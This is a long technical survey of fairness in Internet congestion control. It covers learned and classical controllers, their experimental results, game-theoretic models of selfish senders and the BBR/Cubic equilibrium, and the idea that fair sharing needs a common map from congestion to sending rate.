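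A sender also has difficulty telling whether it has a competitor. In *CCA Reimagined*, Qin, Wang and Shangguan (2026) compared what a sender measures when link capacity falls with what it measures when a new flow joins. The patterns were almost identical. In both cases the RTT rises, throughput drops and some packets may need resending.

One such controller used GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose language model, to set the congestion window according to written instructions. When three of its flows shared simulated links for 120 seconds, their throughputs were uneven at first but nearly identical later in the run. The prompt told the model to avoid crowding out other flows and to let a starved flow catch up quickly. These instructions may not fully explain the similar throughputs, because the prompt also described AIMD. An earlier version had no fairness instructions and left many of the window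 changes to a hand-written AIMD controller. Its flows fluctuated much more, but their long-run averages were also close.

Training without competitors cannot explain every case of unfairness. BBRv3 was not trained, yet two copies of it split the link very unevenly when the buffer was deep.

### The first flow's advantage

A flow alone on a link has usually filled it by the time a second flow arrives, so the first must halve its rate for the two to share equally. AIMD moves the flows toward equal rates, but Aurora's multiplicative rate rule does not, so the policy must output lower actions for the larger flow than for the smaller one.

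Whether a new BBRv3 flow gets a fair share can depend on exactly when it starts. With a 4 BDP buffer, the second flow sometimes joined just after the first had briefly cut its data in flight to measure the base RTT. The second flow could not get much bandwidth at first and left its start-up phase too early. It then estimated the BDP from the low bandwidth it had measured and never reached a fair share. Small variations in start time, caused by noise in the emulator, determined whether this happened.

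### Outdated estimates of the path

Orca's records of minimum RTT and maximum bandwidth can mislead a flow that joins late. The first flow measures both on an empty link. Suppose a second flow joins later on a path with a base RTT of 80 milliseconds. If the queue always adds at least 40 milliseconds and the second flow never gets more than 20 Mbps, that flow records a minimum RTT of 120 milliseconds and a maximum bandwidth of 20 Mbps.

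These two errors push the newcomer's sending rate in opposite directions. If the RTT rises to 160 milliseconds, the first flow calculates a delay of twice its minimum, while the newcomer calculates only 1.33 times its own, which suggests less congestion and favours a higher rate. But the newcomer also calculates that its current 20 Mbps is the highest rate the path has ever supported.

In Orca, the low bandwidth estimate seems to matter more. When Mazilu and colleagues ran Orca against Cubic with a 1 BDP buffer, Orca kept almost the whole link if it started first but was much less aggressive if it started second. Two Orca flows that join at different times plausibly differ in the same way. The goodput ratio can't confirm this because it measures the gap between two copies without showing which was ahead.

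BBR limits the problem by regularly remeasuring its minimum RTT. A learned controller that keeps its lowest reading for the whole connection has no such correction.

### Unequal round-trip times and decision cycles

Mazilu and colleagues next fixed the first flow's base RTT at 20 milliseconds and raised the second flow's in steps to 200 milliseconds. They based the buffer size on the shorter path, so 1 BDP was 250 kilobytes, a tenth of the data needed to fill the 200-millisecond path.

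Vivace flows now shared badly with every buffer size, and the flow with the shorter RTT dominated. The likely cause is Vivace's one-RTT monitor interval. Trying one higher and one lower rate takes at least 40 milliseconds on the short path and 400 milliseconds on the long one. When capacity becomes free, the short-RTT flow can make about ten adjustments before the other makes one. Vivace also takes larger steps when it keeps moving in the same direction, which lets the short-RTT flow increase its rate even faster. Astraea shared almost evenly in this test, which may be due to its fixed decision intervals, its reward for fairness, or both.

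It is unclear whether the proof that Vivace flows converge to equal rates assumes equal RTTs. Dong and colleagues published no experiments with unequal RTTs, and their main convergence tests used an RTT of 30 milliseconds for every flow. Long decision cycles can slow convergence even when RTTs are equal. Liao and colleagues found that Vivace flows took an average of 3.4 seconds to settle near their fair share at 30 milliseconds. At 120 milliseconds, three flows starting 40 seconds apart had barely reached equal shares before they ended. Larger rate steps fixed the slow convergence at 120 milliseconds, but the same setting made flows at 12 milliseconds so unstable that they hardly converged.

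Liao and colleagues also tested five flows with base RTTs between 40 and 200 milliseconds, and Vivace's split was among the more even ones. The longest RTT was five times the shortest, compared with up to ten times in the Sussex test, and the buffer held 2.5 megabytes, compared with at most 1 megabyte. Either difference could explain why Vivace did better than in the Sussex test, but neither group tested them separately.

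BBRv3 can favor the flow with the longer RTT, which starved the shorter-RTT flow when the buffer was 1 BDP. *BBRv2+* (2021) explains the mechanism in the original BBR, which limits data in flight in proportion to the base RTT. If two flows both estimate their bandwidth at 50 Mbps, the one with an RTT of 20 milliseconds estimates a BDP of 125 kilobytes and the one with 200 milliseconds estimates 1,250 kilobytes, so the second is allowed ten times as much data in flight. When both probe for bandwidth and a queue forms, the long-RTT flow has most of the packets in it and gets most of the link. A very shallow buffer cannot hold enough packets for this to happen, and BBRv3 was indeed fairer at 0.2 BDP. It was also fairer at 4 BDP.

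Orca shared bandwidth more evenly than Cubic with the smallest buffer once the second flow's RTT reached 60 milliseconds. With the two larger buffers it was persistently unfair, and the imbalance grew with the difference in RTT. Sage was fairer than Cubic up to about 100 milliseconds and less fair beyond that. None of Sage's training recordings contained flows with different RTTs, and the controllers it learned from can't correct for differences in RTT.

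### Paths with several bottlenecks

The last same-controller fairness test used three 100 Mbps bottlenecks in series. Three short flows each crossed a different bottleneck, and 500 RTTs later a long flow joined that crossed all three. All flows had the same base RTT. Max-min fairness would give each flow 50 Mbps, while proportional fairness would give the long flow 25 Mbps and each short flow 75 Mbps.

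Cubic and BBRv3 came close to the proportional split. With Vivace, the short flows dominated at every RTT and buffer size. The long flow waits in up to three queues, so its actual RTT is longer than the short flows' even though its base RTT is the same. The longer RTT lengthens its monitor intervals, which puts it at the same disadvantage as a flow on a longer path.

Controllers that respond to the amount of delay can also fail here because delay adds up across queues. *Contracts* (2025) analyses AIMD flows that cut their rates when delay passes a fixed threshold, on a path with two bottlenecks. Suppose the threshold is 40 milliseconds of queueing delay. The short flows, which each cross one bottleneck, keep the delay there between 20 and 40 milliseconds. The long flow crosses both, so it measures between 40 and 80 milliseconds and keeps cutting its rate until it starves. Even when every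 flow follows the rule correctly, no single delay threshold can suit flows that cross different numbers of queues.

The long Orca flow got less than its proportional share with the 0.2 BDP buffer and, to a lesser extent, with the 1 BDP buffer. With the 4 BDP buffer, it came close to the max-min share at short RTTs and to the proportional share at longer ones. The long Sage flow sometimes got too much. With the two larger buffers and base RTTs of 20 to 60 milliseconds, it took more than any of the short flows, although each megabit it sent used capacity on three links. None of the learned controllers was trained on networks with several bottlenecks, and it would have been hard to predict from their designs whether the long flow would get too little or too much.

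### The dispute over Aurora

Mazilu and colleagues left Aurora out of these tests, partly because a 2024 study by two of them had found that it performed poorly when several flows competed. Liao and colleagues ran several Aurora flows on an 80 Mbps link with an RTT of 60 milliseconds and a 4.8-megabyte buffer (8 BDP), and one flow took the whole link. They attribute this to Aurora's reward, which favours throughput and ignores other flows.

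Mbrice and Liu got a much milder result when they retrained Aurora for a course project in 2026. Two copies shared a simulated link for 400 monitor intervals, and the second joined after 50. Over 50 runs, the mean Jain's index was 0.901, with a standard deviation of 0.088 and a minimum of 0.672. In one separate run, flows joined one at a time, and the index was 0.99 with two flows and 0.91 with four.

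For two flows, an index of 0.901 corresponds to a split of about 67 to 33, although it sounds close to equality. The typical imbalance was therefore about two to one, and the worst run was equivalent to roughly 85 to 15. Even that is far from one flow taking everything, which would give an index of 0.5.

Mbrice and Liu suggest that the difference comes from the loss rates in training. Their simulator dropped between 0 and 5 per cent of packets at random, which could subtract up to 100 points from the reward in each interval. They think this taught Aurora to cut its sending rate quickly, so two copies slowed down together. They also think the Aurora tested by Liao and colleagues had probably trained with less loss.

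This explanation is weak. Jay and colleagues trained the original Aurora with the same range of random loss, and Liao and colleagues state that the models and parameters they compared came from the original papers. Training with random loss should also have the opposite effect, because a policy that slows down after random losses reduces its throughput without any benefit. Jay and colleagues showed that their policy often sped up after such losses.

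Other differences between the experiments are more plausible causes. Aurora was trained on links of at most 6 Mbps, so the 80 Mbps link was far outside its training range, whereas Mbrice and Liu's two flows together averaged about 3.5 Mbps. Their simulator also leaves out most of the timing noise of real packet processing. The first flow's advantage may also have been small, because at 2.5 per cent per interval a flow can increase its rate by a factor of at most 3.4 in 50 intervals. A newcomer that starts at 30 per cent or more of the link's capacity, as in Aurora's original simulator, also doesn't have to build up from a rate near zero.

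Mbrice and Liu had delayed the second flow because simultaneous starts gave an index of about 0.88, which they considered artificially high. The delayed start gave a slightly higher figure, so on average the head start made no visible difference in their simulator. Nobody has run the original and the retrained model on the same links, which would show whether the model or the test conditions caused the disagreement. Until someone does, tests with real packets suggest that Aurora shares badly with its own copies, and the milder result applies to small simulated links like those it trained on.

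## When a sender gains by being more aggressive

A sender's operator may get more bandwidth by choosing a more aggressive controller than its neighbours use. Game theory studies choices like this, where each participant's result depends on what the others do. Game theorists typically predict a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no participant gains by changing its own behaviour alone. For congestion control, the predictions range from collapse to equal sharing, depending mostly on what senders can choose and how heavily their objectives penalise packet loss.

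### A prisoner's dilemma on one link

Avramopoulos (2018), in *On incremental deployability*, gives a simple example. Two flows share a link with 100 units of bandwidth, and each either follows ordinary congestion control or ignores it. If both are restrained, each gets 50. If only one is aggressive, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. If both are aggressive, congestion wastes most of the link and each gets 15. (The paper's text gives the 90 to the restrained flow, but this must be a slip, because the argument needs the opposite.)

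Against a restrained rival, a flow gets 90 if it is aggressive and 50 if it is restrained. Against an aggressive rival, it gets 15 if it is aggressive and 10 if it is restrained. A flow therefore gets more by being aggressive whatever its rival does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If the flows meet only once, the only equilibrium is for both to be aggressive and get 15 each, even though both would get 50 if they were restrained.

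Repeated play can make restraint worthwhile. Suppose each sender stays restrained until the other is aggressive, and from then on is always aggressive. Suppose also that a payoff in the next round counts δ times as much as one now. A sender that turns aggressive gets 90 once and 15 in every later round, instead of 50 in every round. It is worse off overall if δ is above 8/15, or about 0.53.

Avramopoulos relies on tit-for-tat, a more forgiving strategy that starts with restraint and then copies the other side's previous move. It is an equilibrium in many repeated prisoner's dilemmas, but it narrowly fails with these payoffs. A sender that alternates between aggression and restraint gets 90, 10, 90, 10, which averages the same 50, but the larger payoff comes first. If lone aggression earned 80 instead of 90, tit-for-tat would be an equilibrium for any δ of at least 0.75.

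The argument extends to many senders if each stays restrained only while all the others do. It is still an equilibrium for every sender to be aggressive. Avramopoulos thinks senders on the Internet settled on restraint because TCP has a long record of working and everyone knows that the alternative is congestion collapse.

Fear of retaliation probably doesn't explain much. To retaliate, a sender must know who was aggressive, but Qin and colleagues found that a sender can hardly tell a new competitor from a drop in capacity. The theory fits companies such as Google and Microsoft better, since they can find out what others deploy. But Avramopoulos gives no example of a company that held back because it feared retaliation, and argues only that tit-for-tat is the simplest strategy that would explain the outcome.

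### Senders that set their own AIMD parameters

In *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet* (2002), Akella, Seshan and colleagues studied a game in which each TCP flow tries to maximise its throughput by changing its AIMD parameters, which are the step by which it increases its window and the fraction of the window it keeps after a loss. They used analysis and simulation to find the equilibria, and asked whether a network would still run efficiently at them.

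The efficiency of the equilibria depended on how senders recovered lost packets. With Reno, and routers that dropped packets only when the buffer was full, the equilibria were reasonably efficient. When a Reno sender loses several packets in one window, it often has to wait for a timer before it can recover, so an aggressive Reno flow reduces its own throughput. In a later variant called SACK (selective acknowledgement), the receiver reports exactly which packets arrived, so the sender can quickly resend the missing ones. This removes much of the penalty for aggression, and the equilibria with SACK were very inefficient.

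Christin, Grossklags and Chuang (2004), in *Near rationality and competitive equilibria in networked systems*, restate the SACK result as a formula. If every flow keeps the same fraction of its window after a loss, a flow with step α gets

goodput = c · α / (α + A)

where c is the link's capacity and A is the sum of the other flows' steps. Ten flows with a step of 1 each get 10 Mbps of a 100 Mbps link. If one raises its step to 10, its goodput rises to 52.6 Mbps and the others fall to 5.3. If all ten then use a step of 10, each is back at 10 Mbps, with far more loss.

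Goodput in this formula always rises with the step size α, so the equilibrium step is infinite and the senders have no congestion control. The same is true if flows can change only the fraction they keep after a loss, because the equilibrium fraction is 1 and they never slow down.

The formula includes no penalty for lost packets. *Evolutionary game of N competing AIMD connections* (Ignatenko and Synetskyi, 2017) adds one, subtracting an amount proportional to how often the link overloads from each flow's average throughput. In its model, all flows have the same RTT and lose packets at the same time. A flow that adds α per round trip and keeps a fraction β after a loss reaches a peak rate proportional to α / (1 − β). This gives the 62.5 to 37.5 split for flows that keep 0.7 and 0.5.

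The table applies the model to a 100 Mbps link. A restrained flow adds 1 Mbps per round trip and keeps half its rate after a loss, while an aggressive flow adds 2 Mbps and keeps three quarters. The last column assumes that each overload per 100 round trips is as bad for a flow as losing 2 Mbps.

| Flow 1 / flow 2 | Average throughput (Mbps) | Overloads per 100 round trips | Payoff after penalty |
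|---|---|---|---|
| restrained / restrained | 37.5 / 37.5 | 4 | 29.5 / 29.5 |
| aggressive / restrained | 70 / 15 | 10 | 50 / −5 |
| aggressive / aggressive | 43.8 / 43.8 | 16 | 11.8 / 11.8 |

With this penalty the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and aggression remains the better choice against either opponent until the penalty reaches about 4.8 Mbps. Above 5.4 Mbps, restraint is always better. Between those values, a sender's best choice is the opposite of its opponent's, so a population can settle into a mixture of aggressive and restrained senders. If the penalty is below about 0.5 Mbps, both flows do better when both are aggressive than when both are restrained, because smaller cuts leave less of the link idle.

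Ignatenko and Synetskyi prove the general result for N AIMD rules ordered from most to least aggressive in both parameters. If the penalty for loss is small enough, the most aggressive rule is a dominant strategy, meaning it is a sender's best choice whatever the other senders choose. An aggressive flow keeps all the throughput it gains, but the extra overloads affect every flow on the link.

### Selfish senders that converge to equal rates

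Dong, Li and colleagues (2014), in *PCC*, reached the opposite result. PCC was the predecessor of Vivace, and its senders also search for the rate with the highest utility. Sender i has the utility

u_i = T_i · S(L − 0.05) − x_i · L

where x_i is its sending rate, L is the fraction of packets the link loses, and T_i = x_i(1 − L) is its throughput. The function S(y) = 1 / (1 + e^(sy)) works as a smooth switch. It is close to 1 while loss is well below 5 per cent and close to 0 when loss is well above, and the constant s sets how sharply it changes.

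This switch prevents an inefficient equilibrium. Without it the utility would be T_i − x_i · L, and selfish senders would still end up with equal rates, but their loss rate would approach 50 per cent as their number grew. Ten senders would send 180 Mbps into a 100 Mbps link and lose 44 per cent of their traffic.

A PCC sender compares a higher and a lower rate as Vivace does, but always moves by a fixed fraction ε:

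x_i becomes x_i(1 + ε) if u_i is higher there than at x_i(1 − ε)

x_i becomes x_i(1 − ε) otherwise

Dong and colleagues used an ε of 0.01. They proved that when n senders share one bottleneck and have the same utility, with s at least 100 and at least 2.2(n − 1), exactly one set of rates is stable, and all rates in it are equal. If every sender follows the update rule, each rate converges to within about 2 per cent of that equal rate. Total demand at the stable state exceeds capacity by less than 1/19, so loss stays below 5 per cent.

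The proof assumes a simplified link with no queueing delay, random loss or measurement noise, where the loss rate depends only on the total sending rate and is the same for every sender. It also assumes that all senders update at the same time, each as if the others' rates were fixed. Dong and colleagues conjecture that the result also holds when senders update at different times.

In the paper's example, sender A sends at 90 Mbps and sender B at 10 Mbps on a 100 Mbps link. With s at 100, A compares 90.9 Mbps with 89.1. The higher rate causes 0.9 per cent loss and gives a utility of 87.8, while the lower rate causes no loss and gives 88.5, so A slows down. B compares 10.1 Mbps with 9.9. The higher rate causes only 0.1 per cent loss and gives a utility of 10.01, while the lower rate gives 9.83, so B speeds up. Both senders change their rates multiplicatively, but they move in opposite directions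 because A contributes much more to the congestion.

When the link is overloaded, a sender's utility has one best share for any given loss rate. All senders have the same utility function, so that share is the same for each of them, and the only stable split is an equal one. The theorem's conditions also allow unequal stable splits when two senders exactly fill the link. With s at 100, for example, a 60/40 split is stable because each sender would lose utility by speeding up or slowing down. With s at 200, such splits must be within a quarter of a percentage point of equality, and they cannot occur with three or more senders.

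The result depends much more on the senders' common utility than on their selfishness. In the same model, if three PCC senders share a link and one raises its loss threshold from 5 to 10 per cent, that sender ends up with about 49 per cent of the link and the others with about 25 per cent each. An operator who cares only about throughput would therefore change the utility. The two results differ mostly because Akella and colleagues let the flows choose how aggressive to be, whereas PCC's designers made that choice for every sender in advance.

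### Why senders have not switched congestion control off

Christin and colleagues point out that SACK spread across the Internet without causing the collapse expected at equilibrium. They argue that people do not bother with small gains. In a near-equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, no participant can gain more than a small amount ε by changing its behaviour, and ε can include the cost of modifying one's computer.

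If n flows all use the default step of 1 and one of them adds K to its step, that flow gains

c · K(n − 1) / (n(n + K))

which is always less than cK/n. With 100 flows on a 1,000 Mbps link, a flow that doubles its step gains 9.8 Mbps, or less than 1 per cent of the link's capacity. With enough senders, then, the default can be a near-equilibrium even for a small ε. The argument requires a limit on K, because a flow with an unlimited step could take almost the whole link.

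The gain is small compared with the link's capacity, but the flow in this example started with only 10 Mbps, so its rate has almost doubled. Someone with one laptop may still not think that worth modifying an operating system. A company that serves video from thousands of machines develops the change once and gains on every connection, so the argument is much weaker for large operators.

Users can also take more bandwidth without modifying anything, by opening several standard TCP connections at once, as some download managers do. *TCP Connection Game* (Zhang, Towsley and Gong, 2005) found that if users care only about goodput, each opens as many connections as the system allows, and the loss of efficiency grows without bound as that limit rises. If users also lose something by sending packets, the loss of efficiency is bounded. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why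 parallel connections have not caused a collapse.

The outcome of selfish sending also depends on the network. Shenker argues in *Making Greed Work in Networks* that how switches serve their queues is crucial, and Akella and colleagues found that a simple packet-dropping rule in routers could make the SACK equilibria efficient again.

The pessimistic prediction has nevertheless come partly true. Mishra, Tiu and Leong (2022), in *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?*, attribute Cubic's replacement of New Reno, an improved version of Reno, partly to Cubic's aggressiveness. Cubic flows took bandwidth from New Reno flows, so operators who cared about throughput had little choice but to switch. Cubic is more aggressive than New Reno, but it still backs off after a loss.

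### Choosing between Cubic and BBR

By one estimate, BBR carried more than 40 per cent of the Internet's downstream traffic in late 2019. Mishra and colleagues predicted that it would not replace Cubic completely, because its advantage shrinks as more flows adopt it.

Their model covers the original BBR, which mostly ignores loss and limits its data in flight to twice its estimate of the BDP. Cubic flows keep packets in the buffer even after they back off, so BBR never measures the RTT with an empty queue and overestimates the base RTT. The total amount of data that the BBR flows can keep in the buffer then depends mainly on the buffer's size and much less on the number of BBR flows.

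In the model, if the buffer is 3 BDP and the Cubic flows all lose packets at the same time, the BBR flows together get half of the link's capacity. If two of ten flows on a 100 Mbps link use BBR, each gets 25 Mbps and each Cubic flow gets 6.25 Mbps. With five of each, every flow gets 10 Mbps. Neither kind of flow would then gain by switching, because a Cubic flow that switched to BBR would get 8.3 Mbps, as would a BBR flow that switched to Cubic.

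BBR flows together get a smaller share of the link when the buffer is deeper, so fewer flows use BBR at the equilibrium. By the same equations, the BBR flows get 63 per cent of the link with a 2 BDP buffer and 34 per cent with a 10 BDP buffer. *Conjecture* (Mishra, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) had already suggested that the mixture would depend mainly on buffer size.

To test the prediction, Mishra, Tiu and Leong ran 50 flows over links of 50 and 100 Mbps, with RTTs of 20, 40 and 80 milliseconds and buffers of up to 50 BDP. They ran every possible split between BBR and Cubic ten times, for two minutes each, and checked whether any flow would have gained by switching algorithms. The equilibria were mostly mixed and within the predicted range, except with the deepest buffers. In a separate test with RTTs of 10, 30 and 50 milliseconds, the flows that used Cubic at equilibrium were always those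 with the shortest RTTs. With BBR's second version, which is less aggressive, more flows generally used Cubic at equilibrium.

In Ignatenko and Synetskyi's game with a light penalty, a sender gains by using an aggressive rule no matter how many others use it. Switching to BBR, by contrast, stops benefiting a flow once enough others have switched, and at the equilibrium every flow gets roughly a fair share. But in a test with ten flows and a 2 BDP buffer, the queueing delay hardly changed until all ten flows used BBR. A network can therefore settle on a mixture of BBR and other rules in which no flow gets the low delay that BBR could provide, because no single flow would gain throughput by switching.

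These equilibria concern operators' choice of controller. *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition* (2025) instead uses "equilibrium" to mean the sending rates at which a given set of BBR and Cubic flows would settle.

The prediction covers long flows whose operators care mainly about throughput, and the proof requires equal RTTs. It also allows for links where BBR's average share never falls below the fair share, and on those the equilibrium is all BBR. Researchers have not agreed that every part of the network will stay mixed. *Some of the Internet may be Heading Towards BBR Dominance* (Srivastava, Fund and Panwar, 2023), an experimental study, suggests that parts of it may not. Both controllers remain in wide use in 2026, but this is weak support for the model, because operating-system defaults and Google's decisions about its own servers could also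 explain it.

### Aggression that nobody chose

The players in these games choose how aggressive to be based on their goals, but a controller can also be aggressive without anyone having chosen it. Aurora's aggressiveness toward a competitor, for example, is a side effect of training it alone.

BBR is a less clear case. In a mailing-list discussion of the 2022 paper (Taht, 2022), the BBR developer Neal Cardwell wrote that BBR aims to withstand the losses that occur as other flows come and go, not to get higher throughput than Cubic when long flows compete. He calculated that on a 30-millisecond path with a fair share of 25 Mbps, a Cubic flow cannot use its share if new arrivals cause losses more than about once every two seconds. A controller that ignores such losses avoids this problem, but it also takes bandwidth from Cubic by continuing to send when Cubic backs off.

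The restraints on deliberate selfishness work poorly against this kind of aggression. The effort of modifying a computer may deter a user, but training an aggressive policy need not take more effort than training a gentle one. Retaliation deters only people who know that their own aggression provoked it, and a policy with fixed weights cannot learn from it. But developers who never meant to harm other traffic have a reason to correct the policy once someone measures the harm.

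Unintended aggression can become close to deliberate when people choose a controller for the throughput it gives them. Dropbox, YouTube and Spotify have cited better throughput as a reason for switching to BBR. An operator who compares controllers only by the throughput of its own flows will tend to pick the one that takes the most from others, and may not know where the gain comes from. Developers do the same if they train several policies and keep the one with the highest throughput against competing traffic. The strategies of language-model agents can be selected in a similar way.

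## Why fair sharing needs a common reading of congestion

Two flows can split a link very unequally even when nobody designed or chose either controller to be aggressive. A sender observes only its own packets, so it cannot tell how many other flows are on the link. Suppose a flow sends 1 Mbps over a 4 Mbps link. In one case, three other flows send 1 Mbps each. In another, a single other flow sends 3 Mbps with the same packet timing as the three combined. The first flow measures the same delays and losses in both cases, but its fair share is 1 Mbps in the first case and 2 Mbps in the second.

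*Contracts* argues from this case that flows need prior agreement on what a given level of congestion means. A controller in effect maps a congestion signal, such as queueing delay or the loss rate, to a sending rate, and copies share equally when they all use the same map. This map, which the paper calls a contract, gives the average rate a flow settles at for each value of the signal when it competes with copies of itself. Many designers never wrote one down. Reno's follows from AIMD, which makes its rate proportional to 1/√p, where p is the fraction of packets lost. Vegas tries to keep a fixed number of packets in the queue, which makes its rate proportional to 1/d, where d is the queueing delay.

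### Two flows, one delay

Suppose two flows share a 100 Mbps link and both measure a queueing delay of d milliseconds. If each sends at 2500/d Mbps, the queue settles when their combined rate, 2 × 2500/d, equals 100 Mbps. The delay is then 50 milliseconds and each flow gets 50 Mbps. No other split is stable. If the flows were sending at 80 and 20 Mbps with the same 50-millisecond delay, the rule would set both rates to 50 Mbps, so the faster flow would slow down and the slower one would speed up.

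Now suppose one flow sends at 1000/d and the other at 4000/d. Together they send 5000/d, so the delay is again 50 milliseconds, but the flows get 20 and 80 Mbps. Each flow's rate matches its map, so neither changes its rate. Neither flow is malicious or can detect the cause of the unequal split. The flow with 20 Mbps measures exactly what it would measure as one of five copies sharing the link equally.

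### Controllers with a fragile map, or none

A flow's map from congestion to sending rate can depend on a detail that designers added for another purpose. BBR often runs at its limit on data in flight, which is twice its BDP estimate plus a small constant. The constant was meant to keep throughput high on hardware that handles packets in batches. *Starvation in End-to-End Congestion Control* (Arun, Alizadeh and Balakrishnan, 2022) shows by calculation that without the constant, any division of the link would be stable, even one in which a single flow had everything. In Linux, a code clean-up introduced an error that changed Vegas's map on paths with a short base RTT, and the error remained for 17 years.

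Some controllers have no map. *Contracts* tested 15 controllers from Pantheon, a public test platform, running two to eight copies of each at a time on links of 24, 48 and 96 Mbps. Two controllers carried almost no traffic, and six had a map. The other seven had none, because their copies sent at different rates even though they measured similar delays and losses. Five of those seven got their behaviour from training or optimisation: Indigo (trained by imitation), TaoVA (produced by an offline search) and three versions of PCC, including Vivace.

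Each run lasted only 60 seconds, which may be too short for controllers that converge slowly. Vivace did have a map when the researchers used only data from the 96 Mbps link, which fits the Sussex finding that copies of Vivace shared slow links unevenly.

### Gradual and steep maps

The shape of the common map also matters. A steep map, in which the rate falls quickly as congestion rises, covers a wider range of link speeds, and congestion rises less when more flows join. A gradual map is less sensitive to errors in the signal and gives flows that cross several bottlenecks a more even share. The table compares Vegas with Swift, a data-centre controller whose rate falls with the square of the delay, assuming usable delays between 0.5 and 100 milliseconds.

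| Map | Range of rates | Largest effect of a 1 ms error | Delay with 16 flows, relative to one | Short flow's rate relative to a long flow's, two bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegas, 1/d | 200-fold | 3-fold | 16 times | 2 times |
| Swift, 1/d² | 40,000-fold | 9-fold | 4 times | 4 times |

The conflict between tolerating errors and limiting congestion follows in a few steps. Suppose a flow may read the delay as too high by δ, and its designer wants such an error to cut the rate by at most a factor of ε. The map f must then satisfy

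f(d) / f(d + δ) ≤ ε for every delay d

Let d_min be the delay at which a single flow fills a link of capacity C. At d_min + δ, the map must still give a rate of at least C/ε, at d_min + 2δ at least C/ε², and at d_min + kδ at least C/ε^k. When n flows share the link, each must come down to C/n. If n = ε^k, that cannot happen until the delay reaches at least

d_min + δ · log n / log ε

With a measurement error of 10 milliseconds and an allowed ratio of 2 between flows' rates, eight flows need at least 30 milliseconds more delay than one flow, and 64 flows need at least 60 milliseconds more than one. A map from delay to rate that halves the rate with every extra 10 milliseconds meets this limit, but it is very unfair to long flows because delays add up along a path. If two short flows each measure 50 milliseconds at different bottlenecks, a long flow that crosses both measures 100 milliseconds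 and sends at 1/32 of their rate. With Vegas's map, it would send at half their rate.

### The map inside Astraea

Liao and colleagues found such a map in Astraea's neural network. They fixed the base RTT at 40 milliseconds and the flow's highest recorded throughput at 200 Mbps, then plotted the network's action against delay, with a separate curve for each current bandwidth. On every curve, the network enlarges the window at low delays and shrinks it at high delays. At one delay in between, the balancing delay, the window stays the same size. The map consists of the balancing delays for all the bandwidths.

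Liao and colleagues make a slip in explaining how this equalises shares. They write that the balancing delay increases with a flow's bandwidth, but it has to decrease for bandwidth to move from the larger flow to the smaller, as they say it does. If it increased, a flow at 80 Mbps might balance at 30 milliseconds and a flow at 20 Mbps at 10. At a shared delay of 20 milliseconds, the larger flow would then speed up and the smaller one would slow down, widening the gap. Elsewhere they correctly write that Astraea tolerates more delay when it has little bandwidth. *Contracts* also fits a falling curve to the balancing points in the same plot.

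Nobody wrote this map into Astraea. It emerged from joint training that rewarded equal throughputs.

With this map, a small error in measured delay can starve a flow at low rates. *Contracts* approximates the map as a straight line that reaches zero at a delay of roughly 40 milliseconds. Suppose the line starts at 200 Mbps at zero delay, so that each millisecond of delay lowers the rate by 5 Mbps. Four flows on a 10 Mbps link would settle at 39.5 milliseconds with 2.5 Mbps each, and a flow that measured the delay as half a millisecond too high would target a rate of zero. When the researchers ran four Astraea flows on a 10 Mbps link, the emulator's timing noise starved some of them. This failure occurred outside Astraea's training conditions, which covered links of 40 to 160 Mbps.

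Even flows with identical weights may have different maps. Astraea's inputs include the highest throughput and lowest latency that the flow has recorded, and the plot held both fixed. If a flow that joins late records these values wrongly, as Orca flows can, the same neural network could give it a different balancing delay from the first flow's.

### When copies measure different congestion

To share a link fairly, flows that map congestion to sending rate in the same way also need to measure the same congestion. Packets often wait for reasons unrelated to the bottleneck, for example because a Wi-Fi device sends acknowledgements in batches. The resulting variation in delay, called jitter, can reach tens of milliseconds. A Vegas flow that keeps four packets in the queue aims for a queueing delay of 0.5 milliseconds at 96 Mbps and 0.05 milliseconds at 960 Mbps, so an error of 0.45 milliseconds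 in measuring that delay can change its rate tenfold.

Arun and colleagues proved that a large class of controllers cannot avoid this problem. Their theorem covers any deterministic controller that, when alone on a steady link, uses at least some fixed fraction of the capacity and settles into a narrow band of delays. Let δ be that band's greatest width on all but very slow links. If jitter can exceed 2δ, for any ratio s there is a network on which one of two copies of the controller gets at least s times the other's throughput. For Vivace on a path with a 60-millisecond base RTT, δ is 3 milliseconds, so jitter of just over 6 milliseconds is enough.

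The proof begins with one flow running alone on each of an infinite series of links, each faster than the last by more than the chosen ratio. All the delays lie within a limited range, so two of the links, with capacities C₁ and C₂, must produce almost the same delays. Arun and colleagues then put two flows on a single link of capacity C₁ + C₂. They choose the jitter so that the first flow measures exactly the delays it would have had alone on C₁, and the second those it would have had alone on C₂. A deterministic controller responds to the same measurements in the same way, so the two flows indefinitely keep the very different rates they would have had alone.

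The theorem allows jitter to follow the worst possible pattern, but much simpler disturbances also led to very unequal sharing on an emulated 120 Mbps link. Two flows of Copa, a delay-based controller, got 8.8 and 95 Mbps after a single packet made one of them underestimate its base RTT by 1 millisecond. Two Vivace flows got 9.9 and 99.4 Mbps when one received its acknowledgements only at multiples of 60 milliseconds. The convergence proof for the original PCC assumes that all senders lose the same fraction of their packets. Two PCC flows shared the link fairly when both lost 2 per cent at random, but got 10.3 and 99.1 Mbps when one lost 2 per cent and the other lost none.

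The theorem does not cover Reno and Cubic because they repeatedly fill the buffer and back off, which makes the delay vary widely. In a simulation in which one receiver acknowledged up to four packets at a time, the faster flow's throughput was 2.7 times the slower flow's with Reno and 3.2 times with Cubic.

*Congestion control algorithms are not fair* (Arun, 2022) left open whether a controller could keep delay bounded and still avoid starvation by not letting delay settle into a narrow band. *FRCC* (Agarwal, Arun and Seshan, 2026) presents a controller that does. An FRCC flow uses delay to estimate how many flows share the link instead of what rate to send. If the convention is 10 milliseconds of queueing delay per flow, 40 milliseconds means four flows. Each sender also estimates the link's capacity by briefly enlarging its window and measuring how much the delay rises. In this example,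 it then aims for a quarter of that capacity.

This limits the damage from measurement errors on fast links. If four FRCC flows share a 10 Gbps link and one overestimates the delay by 10 milliseconds, it calculates that there are five flows and aims for 2 Gbps instead of 2.5. With the map 2500/d, the four flows would settle at a delay of 1 millisecond, and the same error would cut one flow's target from 2.5 Gbps to about 230 Mbps.

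Agarwal and colleagues proved that for two FRCC flows with equal base RTTs, jitter cannot push the throughput ratio above 6.6, assuming that their capacity tests do not overlap. That bound still allows a split of 87 to 13. FRCC does not yet handle shallow buffers or competition from other controllers, and its flows still need a shared convention. If one of two flows assumed 10 milliseconds per flow and the other assumed 20, the first would get one third of the link and the second would get two thirds.

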